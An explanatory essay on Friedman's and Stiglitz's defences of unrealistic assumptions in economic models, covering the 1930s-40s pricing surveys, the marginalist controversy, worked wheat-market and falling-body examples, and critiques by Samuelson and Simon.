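# Friedman and Stiglitz on unrealistic assumptions in economic models, and how to decide which simplifications are acceptable

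## What does it mean to call an economic model unrealistic?

An economic model is a simplified description of part of an economy, usually in mathematical form, from which economists derive conclusions. Governments use models to estimate how much revenue a tax will raise, and central banks use them when setting interest rates. Every model starts from assumptions, which the modeller takes as given, and many of these describe real people and firms badly. The economists Milton Friedman and Joseph Stiglitz both defended such models, but on different grounds.

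In *Model Pluralism*, the philosopher Veit (2019) lists the popular complaints that economic models are unrealistic, are too simple, leave out important features of the world, and rest on false assumptions. People tend to use these interchangeably, but a model's simplicity does not determine how many false statements it contains, and a very simple model may contain none.

### An example: the perfectly competitive market

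Suppose that a hundred farms grow wheat. The textbook model of perfect competition assumes roughly the following:

1. Every farm's wheat is the same, so buyers care only about the price.
2. No farm is large enough to move the market price by growing more or less.
3. Buyers and sellers know every price and quality on offer ("perfect information").
4. Each farm chooses the output that brings it the largest profit.

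To get numbers out of this we need costs and demand. Let the marginal cost of wheat, meaning the cost of growing one more bushel, rise with output, so that a farm already growing *q* thousand bushels pays *q* dollars for the next one. If wheat sells at $6, the farm gains on every bushel that costs less than $6 to grow and loses on every bushel that costs more, so it stops at six thousand. At any price *P* it grows *P* thousand bushels, and the hundred farms together supply 100*P* thousand. Let buyers want 1,200 − 100*P* thousand. Supply matches demand when

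100*P* = 1,200 − 100*P*,

which gives a price of $6 and sales of 600 thousand bushels.

Now the government puts a tax of $2 on each bushel. A farm keeps only *P* − 2 per bushel, so total supply becomes 100(*P* − 2), and the same calculation gives a price of $7 and sales of 500 thousand bushels. The prediction is that the tax raises the price by $1, half the amount of the tax, and cuts sales by a sixth. A prediction in this sense is any conclusion about observable facts that follows from the assumptions. It can be about the past as well as the future, so an economist could check it against the records of a tax from 1906.

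### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

The model of this market has many omissions, meaning real things that it leaves out. It has no weather, lorries, bank loans or fertiliser washing off the fields into a river. It also has nobody who sets the price, and the $6 is just the solution to an equation.

Other parts of the model are false. No two harvests are exactly alike, and no buyer knows every price on offer. The second assumption is false even by the model's own arithmetic, because if one farm holds back a thousand bushels, total supply drops to 599 thousand and the price rises to $6.01. An idealisation is a statement like these, which the modeller knows is false but uses anyway.

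In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, the philosopher of economics Mäki uses the courtroom oath to distinguish the two failings. An omission violates "the whole truth", and a false assumption violates "nothing but the truth". A description can leave things out and still be accurate about what it covers. Nobody can avoid omissions. A complete theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of the traders' eyes, an example Mäki takes from Friedman, and no one wants such a theory. But modellers can often avoid false assumptions if they accept harder mathematics. They could write the one-cent effect into the equations, for example, or let buyers know only some of the prices. Sometimes the choice matters a great deal, as in Mäki's example of the market for used cars, where it would be a mistake to assume that the buyer knows as much about the car as the seller does.

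Omissions and falsehoods are harder to separate than the oath suggests, because an omission can become a falsehood when someone draws a new conclusion from the same model. A miller who wants to forecast the price of wheat loses little by ignoring the fertiliser in the river. But an economist who uses the model to argue that $6 is the best price for society as a whole must also assume that growing wheat harms nobody outside the market, which is false if the fertiliser poisons the fish. To list everything a model gets wrong, one therefore has to know its intended use as well as its equations.

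### The pricing surveys

Friedman wrote after a dispute about the fourth assumption, that firms choose whatever brings the largest profit. Marginal revenue is the extra income from selling one more unit. For a small wheat farm, it equals the market price. A large firm has to lower its price on every unit to sell more, so its marginal revenue is less than the price. Both make the most profit at the output where marginal revenue equals marginal cost. Economists of the 1940s called the theory of the firm that starts from this rule "marginalism".

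In the 1930s a group of Oxford economists studying the business cycle asked businessmen how they made decisions. Two of them, R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch, published the findings on prices in 1939, drawing on a questionnaire and follow-up interviews with 38 firms. They reasoned that marginalism applies only if a firm has some estimate of the elasticity of demand for its product (how strongly sales respond to price) and tries to equate marginal revenue and marginal cost. They found little sign of either. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Hall and Hitch on Marginal Cost and Price* (2013), they report that a large share of the firms, possibly more than half, made "no effort, even implicitly" to estimate elasticity or marginal cost. Most of the firms that did make an effort thought the information had little or no bearing on the price. John Maynard Keynes, quoted in the same post, wrote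 in 1939 that most businessmen thought pricing by marginal cost "would rapidly land in bankruptcy anyone who practised it".

The firms described a rule of thumb that Hall and Hitch named "full cost". A manufacturer takes the direct cost of a unit, mostly labour and materials, adds a percentage for overheads, and then adds a customary profit margin, often 10 per cent. With direct costs of $10 and 40 per cent for overheads, full cost before profit is $14 and the price is $15.40. The calculation does not include demand. Heflebower (1955), in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, identifies two accepted principles that the practice seemed to contradict: that demand as well as cost determines price, and that a rational firm equates marginal revenue with marginal cost. A firm that follows the rule could maximize its profit only by accident.

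The detailed figures are in a full Japanese translation of the paper by 宮坂 (Miyasaka), *フル・コスト・プリンシプル研究（2）*. Of the 38 firms, 12 kept to full cost in all circumstances, 15 did so in normal times, and 3 accepted it in principle but could not keep to it when their trade was depressed. The other 8 did not follow the rule, and only one of these seemed to behave roughly as the textbooks describe. The firms also gave reasons for their pricing. They did not know how customers would respond to a different price, and most had a few close rivals whose reactions they could not foresee. They feared that rivals would match a price cut but not a price rise. Changing a price was expensive, and customers disliked it. A large majority also regarded full cost as the "right" price, the one they ought to charge.

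Hall and Hitch themselves called their sample of 38 firms too small and biased. It consisted almost entirely of manufacturers (33, against 3 retailers and 2 builders), and the economists had met many of them through personal introductions. To explain their results, Hall and Hitch argued that a firm which expects rivals to match its price cuts but not its price rises faces a "kinked" demand curve, with a corner at the current price, and so does best to leave the price alone. But as Mongin (1997) points out in *The Marginalist Controversy*, this explanation requires firms that maximise profit and know something about demand, which is what Hall and Hitch had just denied. Later evidence from a much larger sample still supports their basic finding. Altomonte (2015) reported on more than 14,000 European firms, and roughly 75 per cent of those that set their own prices said that they add a markup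 to total cost.

### Lester against Machlup

The American economist Richard Lester approached the question by studying wages. A minimum wage took effect in the American South around 1940 and made labour there more expensive relative to the North. The standard theory implied that southern firms would fall behind northern ones. Yet, as Mongin recounts, employment in some of the affected industries then grew more in the South than in the North. Lester sent companies a questionnaire about how they responded when their relative costs rose, and he published the answers in 1946. The most frequent response was to make production more efficient, followed by using labour-saving equipment, increasing sales effort, and changing the price or quality of the product. Cutting output and employment came last.

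In the wheat example, a farm whose costs rise can only cut output. The firms Lester surveyed ranked that response last and improving efficiency first. Lester saw a further difficulty in the top answer, because a firm that could become more efficient after wages rose had presumably been passing up profits before.

Fritz Machlup, an Austrian-born economist and the theory's main defender, replied in the same year to Lester and to Hall and Hitch together. He argued that questionnaires reach unrepresentative samples and that businessmen and economists mean different things by the same words. He conceded that the answers showed the simplest textbook case, short-run profit maximisation under perfect competition, to be inadequate, but he argued that other marginalist models could accommodate them. Full-cost pricing, for instance, might work as a cartel device, because if every firm in a trade applies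 the same formula, they all arrive at the same price and nobody undercuts anybody. This is a reasonable reading of some of the Oxford interviews, but it leaves unclear what answer from a businessman Machlup would have accepted as evidence against the theory.

Machlup's last argument was the influential one. A driver overtaking a lorry does not calculate speeds and distances, although a theorist explaining the manoeuvre would use them. In the same way, Machlup held, economists use marginal cost and marginal revenue to predict whether prices, output and employment will rise or fall after a change, not to describe what managers think. Mongin thinks the argument had little force against these particular opponents, and he seems right, because Lester's evidence was largely about how employment moves after a change in wages, which is the sort of prediction Machlup said the theory was for.

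By about 1955 most economists in America and Britain considered the matter closed in marginalism's favour. Heflebower had helped to persuade the Americans at a conference in 1953, where he showed that profit margins rose and fell roughly with demand over the business cycle, so demand entered into prices after all. Mongin is unimpressed. The theory supplied an exact formula for the margin,

(*P* − *MC*) / *P* = 1 / *e*,

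where *MC* is marginal cost and *e* is the elasticity of demand. If a 1 per cent rise in price loses a firm 4 per cent of its sales, its margin should be a quarter of the price; if it loses 2 per cent, half. Heflebower could have tried to test this and did not. Looking back in 1967, Machlup, in *Theories of the Firm*, wrote that "no clear decision" was possible about the outcome.

Hall, Hitch and Lester believed their surveys showed that economists had said something untrue about how firms behave, not just that they had neglected some detail of office life. The two sides could not agree on whether marginalists had claimed that firms actually make marginal calculations, or only that firms end up where such calculations would have put them.

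### Two defences and an open question

Milton Friedman took up the general issue in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), which is still the most famous piece of writing on method in economics. He argued that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose in hand, and that false assumptions don't count separately against it. He therefore thought that what businessmen say about their own calculations was largely irrelevant. Mäki (2009) observes in *The debate over F53 after fifty years* ("F53" is a common shorthand for the essay) that much of the essay is easier to follow with the surveys in mind.

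Joseph Stiglitz received the Nobel prize in 2001 for work on markets in which some people know more than others. That work showed what happens without the third assumption in the list above. In 2011, after the financial crisis, he argued that a model, like a horse's blinders, is useful because it directs attention by shutting things out, but fails when it shuts out something essential to the problem.

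Both positions allow a modeller to simplify, but neither slogan provides a way to judge what may be left out. Andrea Saltelli, who works on the quality of mathematical models, discusses both in *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017), where he considers how to audit models. He responds to Friedman's claim that more significant theories tend to have more unrealistic assumptions by asking "significant to whom?" He finds Stiglitz's version more sober but still incomplete, because somebody has to decide what to omit, and he argues that this decision needs "criteria, both technical and ethical". The technical criteria concern whether the model is still relevant and reasonable after the omission. The ethical criteria concern the normative premises behind the choice, meaning judgements about what is good, fair or important, and whether the modeller has stated them openly. The wheat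 model raises both kinds of question. How much its predicted price would change if the river were included is a technical question. The miller and the people who fish downstream could agree on the answer and still disagree about whether the river belongs in the model.

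## What did Friedman argue in 1953?

Friedman thought economists should keep differences in what people want, like those between the miller and the people downstream, out of the testing of theories. His essay opens with a distinction borrowed from John Neville Keynes, the father of John Maynard, between positive economics, which is about what is, and normative economics, which is about what ought to be. Friedman says positive economics should predict the consequences of a change in circumstances, which "in principle" it can do without taking any ethical position. Normative economics depends on positive economics, because anyone who recommends a policy relies on a prediction of what will happen if the government adopts it.

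Friedman judged that most disputes over economic policy among disinterested citizens in Western countries came from different predictions about a policy's effects, rather than from different values. He used the minimum wage as an example. Both sides wanted workers to earn a "living wage", but supporters predicted that the law would raise low wages without putting many people out of work, while opponents predicted that the lost jobs would outweigh the gains. If economists could establish who was right, much of the dispute would end, though people might still disagree over the law's social or political effects. Friedman added that his judgement was itself a factual claim, which evidence could overturn. He supported it with further examples, such as tariffs and trade unions, but with no systematic evidence.

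If agreement on policy depends on agreement about predictions, then how economists test theories matters for policy. People are tempted to reject a theory when they dislike its policy implications, so economists need a test for ruling out bad theories, and both sides of a policy debate must be able to accept it. Friedman believed that complaints about unrealistic assumptions did not provide one.

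### Prediction as the test

Friedman describes a theory as partly a language and partly a set of claims about the world. The language works like a filing system. "Supply" and "demand" are two drawers, useful for a consumer good such as bread because few influences on its price belong in both. They are much less useful for daily movements in share prices. For example, a rumour of a new tax on profits affects both people who might sell shares and people who might buy them, so it could go in either drawer. Nobody can refute a filing system, so only the theory's claims about the world need testing, and the only test Friedman allows is the "comparison of its predictions with experience".

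Friedman says economists should reject a hypothesis if experience contradicts its predictions frequently, or more often than it contradicts those of a rival. They can never prove a hypothesis, but they may place great confidence in one that has survived many chances to fail. The predictions that count are those about the phenomena the hypothesis is supposed to explain. Most of the essay's argument depends on this restriction. Economists want the theory of the firm to explain prices and output, so it doesn't have to predict what a manufacturer tells an interviewer about his calculations. Friedman compares questionnaires like those of Hall and Hitch to asking people in their eighties how they account for their long lives. He concedes in a footnote that such surveys may help economists think of new hypotheses, but he finds them "almost entirely useless" as tests.

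In another footnote, Friedman grants that Lester had cited the right sort of evidence, on how employment responded to American minimum wages and to the Papen plan, a German recovery programme of 1932. Of the other papers he lists from the dispute, only a brief comment by the economist George Stigler took up this evidence. Friedman complains that Machlup, who was on his side, came "perilously close" to presenting marginalism as a tautology, a statement true by definition that no observation could contradict.

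More than one theory can pass the test. In the wheat model, a tax of $2 a bushel raised the price by $1. Suppose the records showed a rise of $2 instead, from $6 to $8. That would fit a model in which farms can grow any amount at a constant cost of $6 a bushel. It would also fit the original model if demand grew at the same time, from 1,200 − 100*P* to 1,400 − 100*P*, because farms would then supply 100(8 − 2) = 600 thousand bushels and buyers would want 1,400 − 800 = 600 thousand. Sales figures could distinguish the two explanations, since the constant-cost model predicts sales of only 400 thousand. But Friedman, who uses a tax of this kind as his example, points out that an infinite number of other hypotheses would remain.

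Among these, economists choose by simplicity and fruitfulness. A theory is simpler if a forecaster needs to know less to use it. It is more fruitful if its predictions are more precise, cover a wider area and suggest more research. He admits that nobody can define either quality in a completely objective way.

Economists can also seldom run experiments. Sometimes events supply clear evidence, as in great inflations, where large increases in the quantity of money accompany large increases in prices. Usually the evidence is indirect and slow to come, and refuted theories keep "cropping up again". Friedman thinks this difficulty explains why people look at assumptions. It may take years to find out whether a theory predicts employment correctly, but anyone can quickly ask a businessman whether he calculates marginal cost.

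### "Wildly inaccurate" assumptions

In the essay's most quoted passage, Friedman says that truly important hypotheses have assumptions that are "wildly inaccurate descriptive representations of reality", and that in general "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". His reason is that an important theory explains much by little. It picks a few crucial elements from many circumstances and predicts correctly from those alone, and its success shows that the other circumstances were irrelevant to the thing predicted. He adds in a footnote that unrealistic assumptions do not guarantee a significant theory. Mäki objects that one could make a theory still less realistic by assuming that businessmen try to maximise their losses. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, answers that the footnote already covers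 such cases.

Friedman concludes that an important hypothesis "must be descriptively false in its assumptions", but his argument shows only that a powerful theory will leave out a great deal. Omissions need not make a description false. Economists often express them as falsehoods, though, saying that all wheat is the same instead of leaving differences in quality out of the wheat model. This makes Friedman's conclusion less careless than it looks, but it is still stronger than his argument supports.

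In the next paragraph, Friedman restates the point "less paradoxically". He argues that assumptions are never realistic descriptions, so economists should ask whether they are good enough approximations "for the purpose in hand", and find out by checking whether the theory's predictions are accurate enough. Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, treats this as the key to the essay. Hoover reads Friedman as denying only that inspecting the assumptions is a separate test from checking the theory's implications. The text supports this reading, since Friedman says the two supposed tests "reduce to one".

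Friedman's wording makes the essay harder to interpret. Hoyningen-Huene counted 73 uses of "assumption" or "assumptions", 37 of them in quotation marks that Friedman never explains. He suggests that Friedman used the quotation marks to signal a weaker commitment than the word usually implies. To assume something ordinarily means to accept it as true without proof, but an economist can assume that agents are perfectly rational without believing that anyone is. Mäki is more critical and calls the essay an "F-Mix", a mixture of ambiguous and inconsistent elements that readers can combine into several different positions.

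Friedman had a policy of not replying to critiques of the essay. When he reread it in 2002 or 2003, he found it basically right, according to a remark by Mäki that Hoyningen-Huene cites. But Basharzad, in *Milton Friedman Regretted Writing "The Methodology of Positive Economics"*, reports that the economist Deirdre McCloskey recalls a letter in which Friedman told her he regretted the piece. Her memory of one letter is weak evidence, and Friedman never said so in public.

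### The ball and the feather

Friedman's main illustration comes from physics. In a vacuum, a body dropped from rest falls a distance

*s* = ½*gt*²

in *t* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 32 feet per second per second. For a drop of 400 feet this gives 400 = 16*t*², so *t*² = 25 and the fall takes 5 seconds.

Anyone who applies the formula to a ball dropped from a roof is making the as-if claim that the ball behaves as it would in a vacuum. Testing this claim by its assumption would mean measuring the air pressure, which is about 15 pounds per square inch, and asking whether 15 is close enough to zero. Friedman calls this a foolish question by itself. The same pressure is 2,160 pounds per square foot, or 0.0075 tons per square inch, and none of these numbers is large or small without something to compare it with.

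The error in the fall time does provide a comparison. Bohren (2004), in *Dimensional analysis, falling bodies*, derives an estimate for objects that are more or less spherical. As long as the effect is small, air lengthens the fall by a fraction of roughly

0.05 × (density of air ÷ density of object) × (height ÷ diameter).

In Bohren's round figures, a shot put is 10,000 times as dense as air and 10 centimetres across. A drop of 400 feet, or 122 metres, is about 1,220 diameters, so the error is 0.05 × 0.0001 × 1,220, or 0.6 per cent. The shot takes 5.03 seconds to fall instead of 5.

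The error is larger for a tennis ball, at about 30 per cent, and the ball takes around six and a half seconds to fall. Bohren rounds the ball's density to a thousand times that of air, which would make the error 6 per cent. But a regulation ball weighs about 58 grams and is under 7 centimetres across, so it is only some 300 times as dense as air.

The estimate fails for a feather, which stops accelerating almost as soon as someone lets go of it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Biohybrid chiral materials for an ultralight reconfigurable flying robot*, measured guinea-fowl feathers falling at 0.40 metres per second. At that speed, a feather takes about five minutes to fall 400 feet. The formula is wrong by a factor of sixty for the feather but nearly perfect for the shot, even though the air pressure is the same for both.

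Thinner air does not always make the formula more accurate, either. Friedman imagines a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet and timed until it reaches 20,000. The pressure is well below 15 pounds the whole way, so the assumption of a vacuum is closer to the truth than it was at the roof. But the prediction is worse, because the ball falls much farther and moves much faster. The formula gives 25 seconds. If the air is half as dense as at sea level, Bohren's estimate for the shot put gives an error of nearly 8 per cent, or almost two seconds.

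This explains Friedman's odd claim that "the assumptions are false for a feather because the theory does not work". Literally, the assumption of a vacuum is false for the ball too. He means that whether an air pressure of 15 pounds per square inch counts as zero depends on whether the formula gives the right answer for the object, so one cannot decide it beforehand by reading a pressure gauge.

However, one can sometimes tell whether a simplification is acceptable before testing it. Bohren's estimate shows that the formula will work well for a shot put but badly for a tennis ball. Friedman allows for this, noting that physicists have a more general theory from which they can calculate the effects of some disturbing factors. They developed it largely by trying to explain the errors of the simple theory. He would add that they trust the general theory because its predictions have held up. Economists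 often have no such theory for working out how far real markets can depart from perfect competition before the wheat model fails.

Friedman gives two standards for deciding when a theory's error is too large. The first applies when a rival theory is equally acceptable on all other grounds. If the rival is more accurate, the formula is not good enough, however small its error. The second applies when a better theory takes more resources to use, in which case the gain in accuracy has to justify the extra resources. To get 5.03 seconds for the shot put, one must know its size and density as well as the height, and for an exact answer one must solve an equation with hyperbolic cosines. Someone timing the fall with a hand-held stopwatch would gain nothing from this calculation, but a laboratory that measures fall times to a thousandth of a second would have to do it.

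By the same reasoning, some false assumptions have almost no effect on a prediction. Hoyningen-Huene points out that Friedman was mistaken about his own example, because gravity weakens with height and so the acceleration is not quite constant even in a vacuum. Bohren estimates the relative error as the height of the drop divided by the radius of the Earth. For a 400-foot drop, this changes the fall time by about a ten-thousandth of a second.

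The example also limits what Friedman is defending. The formula alone is false for feathers. Physicists accept it together with a statement of where it works and how large its errors are under various conditions. Friedman calls this specification "an essential part of the hypothesis" and says people are especially likely to revise it as they learn more. A modeller who says "it's only a simplification" but cannot say when the simplification holds has therefore not finished stating the theory. This point is still relevant to recent work. *Predictive economics* (Pereira, 2025) uses Friedman's predictive standard to support machine learning in economics, but warns that models which predict well in stable conditions may fail when a policy changes and people adapt to it.

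### Leaves, billiard players and firms

Friedman next makes up a hypothesis about trees, that leaves are positioned as if each one deliberately sought the most sunlight it could get, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any unoccupied position. Some of its implications are correct. Leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, but less so, or not at all, on the northern slope of a hill or where something shades the south side. Leaves do not think or move about, but Friedman replies that the hypothesis is not that they do, only that their density is the same as if they did.

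Friedman then offers a better hypothesis. Sunlight helps leaves grow, so more of them survive where there is more sun, and this passive growth produces the same pattern as deliberate choice would. He prefers this account because it belongs to a more general theory, which covers many things besides the position of leaves and has survived more tests that could have refuted it. He denies that he prefers it for its realism. A reader who cares about realism will choose the same hypothesis, though, and it is hard to think of a case in which Friedman's reason and the realist's would favor different hypotheses for long.

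Hoyningen-Huene distinguishes two kinds of false assumption in the essay, a difference that Friedman does not mention. With the ball, the physicist simplifies the real situation and can undo the simplification gradually, adding back some air and then the change in gravity with height. With the leaves, the theorist replaces the real cause, growth, with calculation, which has about the same effect but cannot be turned into growth by a series of small corrections. The replacement is safe only where something makes the two causes produce similar results, as survival does for leaves. Agreement between them also takes time. If a gardener turned a potted tree around, leaves that could move would rearrange themselves at once, while real leaves would need to grow.

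Friedman applies the argument to people with the example of an expert billiard player, which he had first used in 1948 with the statistician Leonard Savage. One could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the mathematical formulas for the best directions of travel, judges the angles exactly by eye and calculates at lightning speed, though nobody believes that he does. Friedman is confident in the hypothesis because a player who could not somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert. He adds that the player, if asked how he does it, may say that he "just figures it out", and then rub a rabbit's foot to make sure.

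Friedman says it is a short step from here to the claim that, over a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they were trying to maximise their expected returns and had all the information they needed to succeed. This claim covers the third and fourth assumptions of the wheat model, perfect information and profit maximisation. When a businessman says that he prices at average cost, Friedman thinks the answer is about as helpful as that of the player with the rabbit's foot.

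For firms, survival in business plays the role that expertise plays for individuals. Friedman allows that firms may act from habit, by chance or for any other reason. Those whose behaviour happens to agree with maximisation prosper and gain the means to expand, while the rest lose resources and survive only with outside support. He calls this "natural selection" and acknowledges that the economist Armen Alchian had published a paper similar in spirit in 1950.

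The wheat farms show how this mechanism would work. At a price of $6, a farm that grows *q* thousand bushels takes in 6*q* thousand dollars. Its growing costs, the sum of all its marginal costs, are ½*q*² thousand dollars. It has the most left after these costs, $18,000, when it grows six thousand bushels. Suppose each farm also has to pay $17,500 a year for rent, machinery and the family's living expenses. A farm then breaks even at five or seven thousand bushels and loses money outside that range. After some bad years, the remaining farms all grow between five and seven thousand bushels, and those closest to six thousand have the most money left to buy their neighbours' land. An economist who assumed that every farmer calculates marginal cost would predict their output fairly well, although perhaps none of them does.

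The result depends on how hard times are. If rent, machinery and living expenses total only $10,000, farms growing anywhere from two to ten thousand bushels can stay in business, so bankruptcy alone does little to bring them near six thousand. The argument then depends on the better farms expanding until they have taken over most of the land, which may be slow. Friedman does not estimate how fast selection works in any real industry.

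Friedman gives even more weight to the fact that economists have applied the hypothesis to countless particular problems without its implications being contradicted. But he doesn't list these successes. He explains that the evidence is scattered through articles and memoranda whose writers were not trying to test the hypothesis, and that it becomes part of the "tradition and folklore" of a science. This is the weakest passage in the essay, because Friedman's own standard is that a hypothesis should be judged by its record of predictions, and instead of presenting that record he appeals to the fact that economists have gone on using the theory.

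### What assumptions are good for

Friedman argues that assumptions cannot serve as a separate test of a theory, but he suggests, more tentatively, that they have three uses. They are often the most concise way to state a theory, they sometimes allow an indirect test of it, and they can help to specify the conditions under which it holds.

Friedman's leaves example shows how one simple hypothesis can replace many separate rules. The hypothesis that leaves seek the most sunlight sums up an endless list of rules about leaf density, such as one for level ground with no obstructions and another for the north slope of a wooded hill. It also shows how to extend the list.

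An economical statement of this kind belongs to the abstract model, which Friedman thinks should be exact. In the model, the air pressure in a vacuum is zero, not "small", and a competitive farm faces a perfectly flat demand curve, although a real farm among a hundred can move the price by a cent. Approximation enters through the rules for applying the model to the world, which nobody can make complete. Friedman illustrates this with a chalk mark on a blackboard. Someone drawing a demand curve can treat the mark as a line with no width. Someone colouring a map must treat it as a surface, because lines with no width would never fill the map. A chalk manufacturer must treat it as a solid, because making the mark uses up chalk.

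Assumptions can be tested indirectly because an assumption for one purpose can be a prediction for another. Friedman's example is basing-point pricing, in which every seller charges the price at an agreed town plus freight from there, wherever the goods actually come from, so a buyer gets the same quotation from all of them. An economist who assumes that firms seek profit by any means, including monopoly, can predict the kind of industry in which this practice will appear. A government lawyer deciding whom to prosecute for conspiracy starts from the practice, supposes that firms set it up to collude, and predicts that their files will contain incriminating letters and memoranda. The lawyer is thus trying to establish the intentions that the economist assumed. If the theory succeeds for one of them, the other gains some confidence in it too. How much depends on how closely the two kinds of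 fact are related.

On this account, evidence about assumptions has some value, which is hard to reconcile with Friedman's treatment of the surveys. "Managers estimate marginal cost" could be treated as an implication of the theory, and most of the 38 firms that Hall and Hitch studied contradicted it. Friedman could reply that managers' thoughts and market prices are only distantly related, so the interviews are weak evidence. That would be a judgement of degree, which people can reasonably dispute, and it would not show that the interviews were almost entirely useless.

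Friedman accepts that people's judgements of a hypothesis vary with their training. One of his examples is the hypothesis that in competitive industries employers' own prejudices have no effect on whom they hire. He says an economist will find this plausible because it assumes that employers pursue money single-mindedly, an assumption that has worked well in other parts of economics. A sociologist has seen no such successes and will ask for more evidence. Only testing the hypothesis's predictions can settle the matter, but until someone does, people must judge on the evidence they have. Friedman therefore concedes that nobody can weigh the evidence for a hypothesis completely "objectively", even though his essay begins by hoping for a science on which people of different politics can agree.

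Friedman gave this indirect evidence considerable weight in his own research. Hoover cites a thought experiment that Friedman published with the economic historian Anna Schwartz in 1963. They imagine that for ninety years the output of dressmakers' pins rose and fell regularly ahead of the business cycle and correlated with consumer spending as well as one could wish. They write that this would not persuade them to adopt a pin theory of the cycle, because pins are a trifling part of the economy and nobody can suggest how they would affect the rest of it. Money, by contrast, is used throughout the economy, and one can imagine the channels through which it acts. Hoover concludes that Friedman cared about finding true causes. At the least, he did not accept a theory merely because it fitted the facts it was supposed to explain. He also sometimes objected to other people's assumptions. *Das Milton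 Friedman Problem* recalls that in 1947 he attacked the theory of market socialism for being unrealistic.

### Cigarettes in peace and war

Friedman's best economic example illustrates the third use, specifying where a theory holds. He considers an increase in the cigarette tax that everyone expects to last, and predicts that an economist will get the effect on retail prices broadly right by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors with identical products. The assumption is plainly false, since there are few manufacturers and each spends heavily to persuade smokers that its brand is different. But the tax falls on all of them alike, and for this problem their similarities matter more than their differences.

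The same assumption fails for the Second World War. The government had set maximum prices for cigarettes, and the firms' costs must have risen. In the wheat model, if costs rise by $2 a bushel while the law holds the price at $6, each farm cuts its output from six thousand bushels to four thousand. Competitive cigarette makers would also have cut back, but output rose substantially, and sellers kept to the legal prices reasonably well. Friedman's explanation is that each firm wanted to protect its market share and brand name, especially since the wartime tax on excess profits meant that the government in effect bore much of the cost of doing so. Brands were therefore the main influence on wartime output, although an economist could ignore them when studying the cigarette tax.

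Even for wheat farming, the standard example of perfect competition, Friedman says the model may be a poor guide to why local grain elevator operators pay different prices. He argues that economists can consistently treat the same firm as a perfect competitor for one problem and a monopolist for another, just as they can treat the same chalk mark as a line, a surface or a solid. Whether it is acceptable to call an industry perfectly competitive therefore depends on the problem being studied.

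Friedman was unimpressed by earlier efforts to avoid the choice by building the brands into the model from the start. The economists Edward Chamberlin and Joan Robinson had tried something like this in the 1930s with theories of monopolistic and imperfect competition. If the differences between brands are essential, Friedman argued, each brand is a separate product and each firm is its own industry. The theory then has no cigarette industry, so economists cannot use it to predict what a tax on the industry would do. He would have welcomed a more general theory that covered both the cases where brands matter and those where they don't, since it would also show when the simpler model was good enough. But such a theory would need implications that the facts could contradict, and he thought the theory of monopolistic competition had none of any interest.

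Without such a theory, economists have to recognise in advance which case they are in. Friedman says they would "doubtless" have seen beforehand that perfect competition was the wrong model for wartime cigarettes, but he does not say how. In his conclusion he complains that arguing about realistic assumptions has led economists to neglect the limits within which their theories are valid. He asks for criteria to determine which model suits which problem and which circumstances most affect its accuracy. He offers few himself and doubts that anyone could write them all down. He thinks the ability to judge what can be disregarded in a particular case "cannot be taught", and that economists acquire it only through experience and by working among scientists who have it.

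## Does successful prediction excuse false assumptions?

Friedman left economists with little besides experience to tell them which false assumptions they can ignore. Most of his critics agreed that theories should predict well and that all theories simplify, but they disputed his claim that examining the assumptions adds nothing. Economists often want to use a theory in situations where nobody has tested it, and the critics argued that a false assumption can then be a warning that the theory may fail.

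### Samuelson's three sets

Friedman's position is still known as the "F-twist", a nickname his Keynesian rival Paul Samuelson gave it in 1963. It is the view that false assumptions do not count against a theory and may even count in its favour. As Samuelson put it, a theory is justified if some of its consequences are accurate enough to be useful, and the unrealism of its assumptions is "quite irrelevant to its validity and worth".

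*Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) sets out the logic of his objection. Let *B* be the theory, *C* the set of all its consequences, and *A* its assumptions, a shorter set of statements from which the whole theory follows. The three sets are logically equivalent, so anyone who accepts one has to accept the others. A theory with false assumptions therefore can't have wholly true consequences. Every statement implies itself, so if the false assumption "each farmer knows every price" belongs to *A*, it also belongs to *C*.

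Suppose the wheat model correctly predicts market prices and sales for every tax the government has tried, and call these true consequences *C*⁻. For a tax of *t* dollars a bushel, the model gives a price of 6 + *t*/2 dollars and sales of 600 − 50*t* thousand bushels. These results follow from the model's demand and supply equations alone, so call those equations *A*⁻, the part of the assumptions *A* needed to derive *C*⁻. In Samuelson's view, the tax records support *A*⁻ but not the rest of *A*, which includes the claim about what farmers know.

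Friedman could accept Samuelson's logic, because he never said that all the consequences of a useful theory are true, only that the ones that matter are about the phenomena the theory is for. Samuelson's argument also treats every statement as either true or false, although economists work mostly with approximations. The assumption that a single farm cannot move the price of wheat is false, and it does lead to an error in the consequences, as Samuelson says it must, but the error is only one cent.

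Samuelson's remedy, keeping the true part of a theory and dropping the rest, also has a drawback. The two equations summarise what happened under past taxes, but only the full theory predicts what will happen if fertiliser becomes more expensive, because it includes a reason why farms supply what they do. Stanley Wong made a more general form of this complaint in 1973, arguing that Samuelson's demand for equivalence "denies a theory any explanatory content", while Friedman's focus on prediction ignores whatever explanatory content a theory has. Wong wanted theories that answer the question "Why?". Samuelson was not persuaded by this kind of criticism, and in 1983 he still sided with the physicist Ernst Mach, for whom good theories were "merely economical descriptions of the complex facts" (quoted in Dow 2022, *Unification and Pluralism in Economics*).

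Herbert Simon, who studied how people in organisations make decisions, spoke in the same 1963 debate and thought the other critics had conceded too much. In *Testability and Approximation* he divides the theory of the firm into three propositions: businessmen want to maximise profits (X), they can and do make the necessary calculations (Y), and prices and quantities therefore settle where firms' profits are greatest (Z). Friedman defends the theory by supposing that economists have tested Z and found it true, so they need not worry about Y. But Simon points out that nobody has observed whether firms are at their most profitable positions, and he cannot imagine how anyone would, since the observer would have as much trouble finding the best position as the firm does. He concludes that any credibility Z has must come from true statements about businessmen, and that the evidence is heavily against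 Y.

Simon is right that an economist cannot look at a farm and see that six thousand bushels is the best output. Friedman's supporters would say that an economist doesn't have to. The theory also implies that a $2 tax raises the price by $1, which economists can check against market records. Simon's argument therefore weakens claims that markets bring about the best outcome more than it weakens predictions about how prices change. He wanted economists to replace Y with something true. Until they did, he would excuse a false assumption only where it was close enough to reality for the conclusions to be nearly right.

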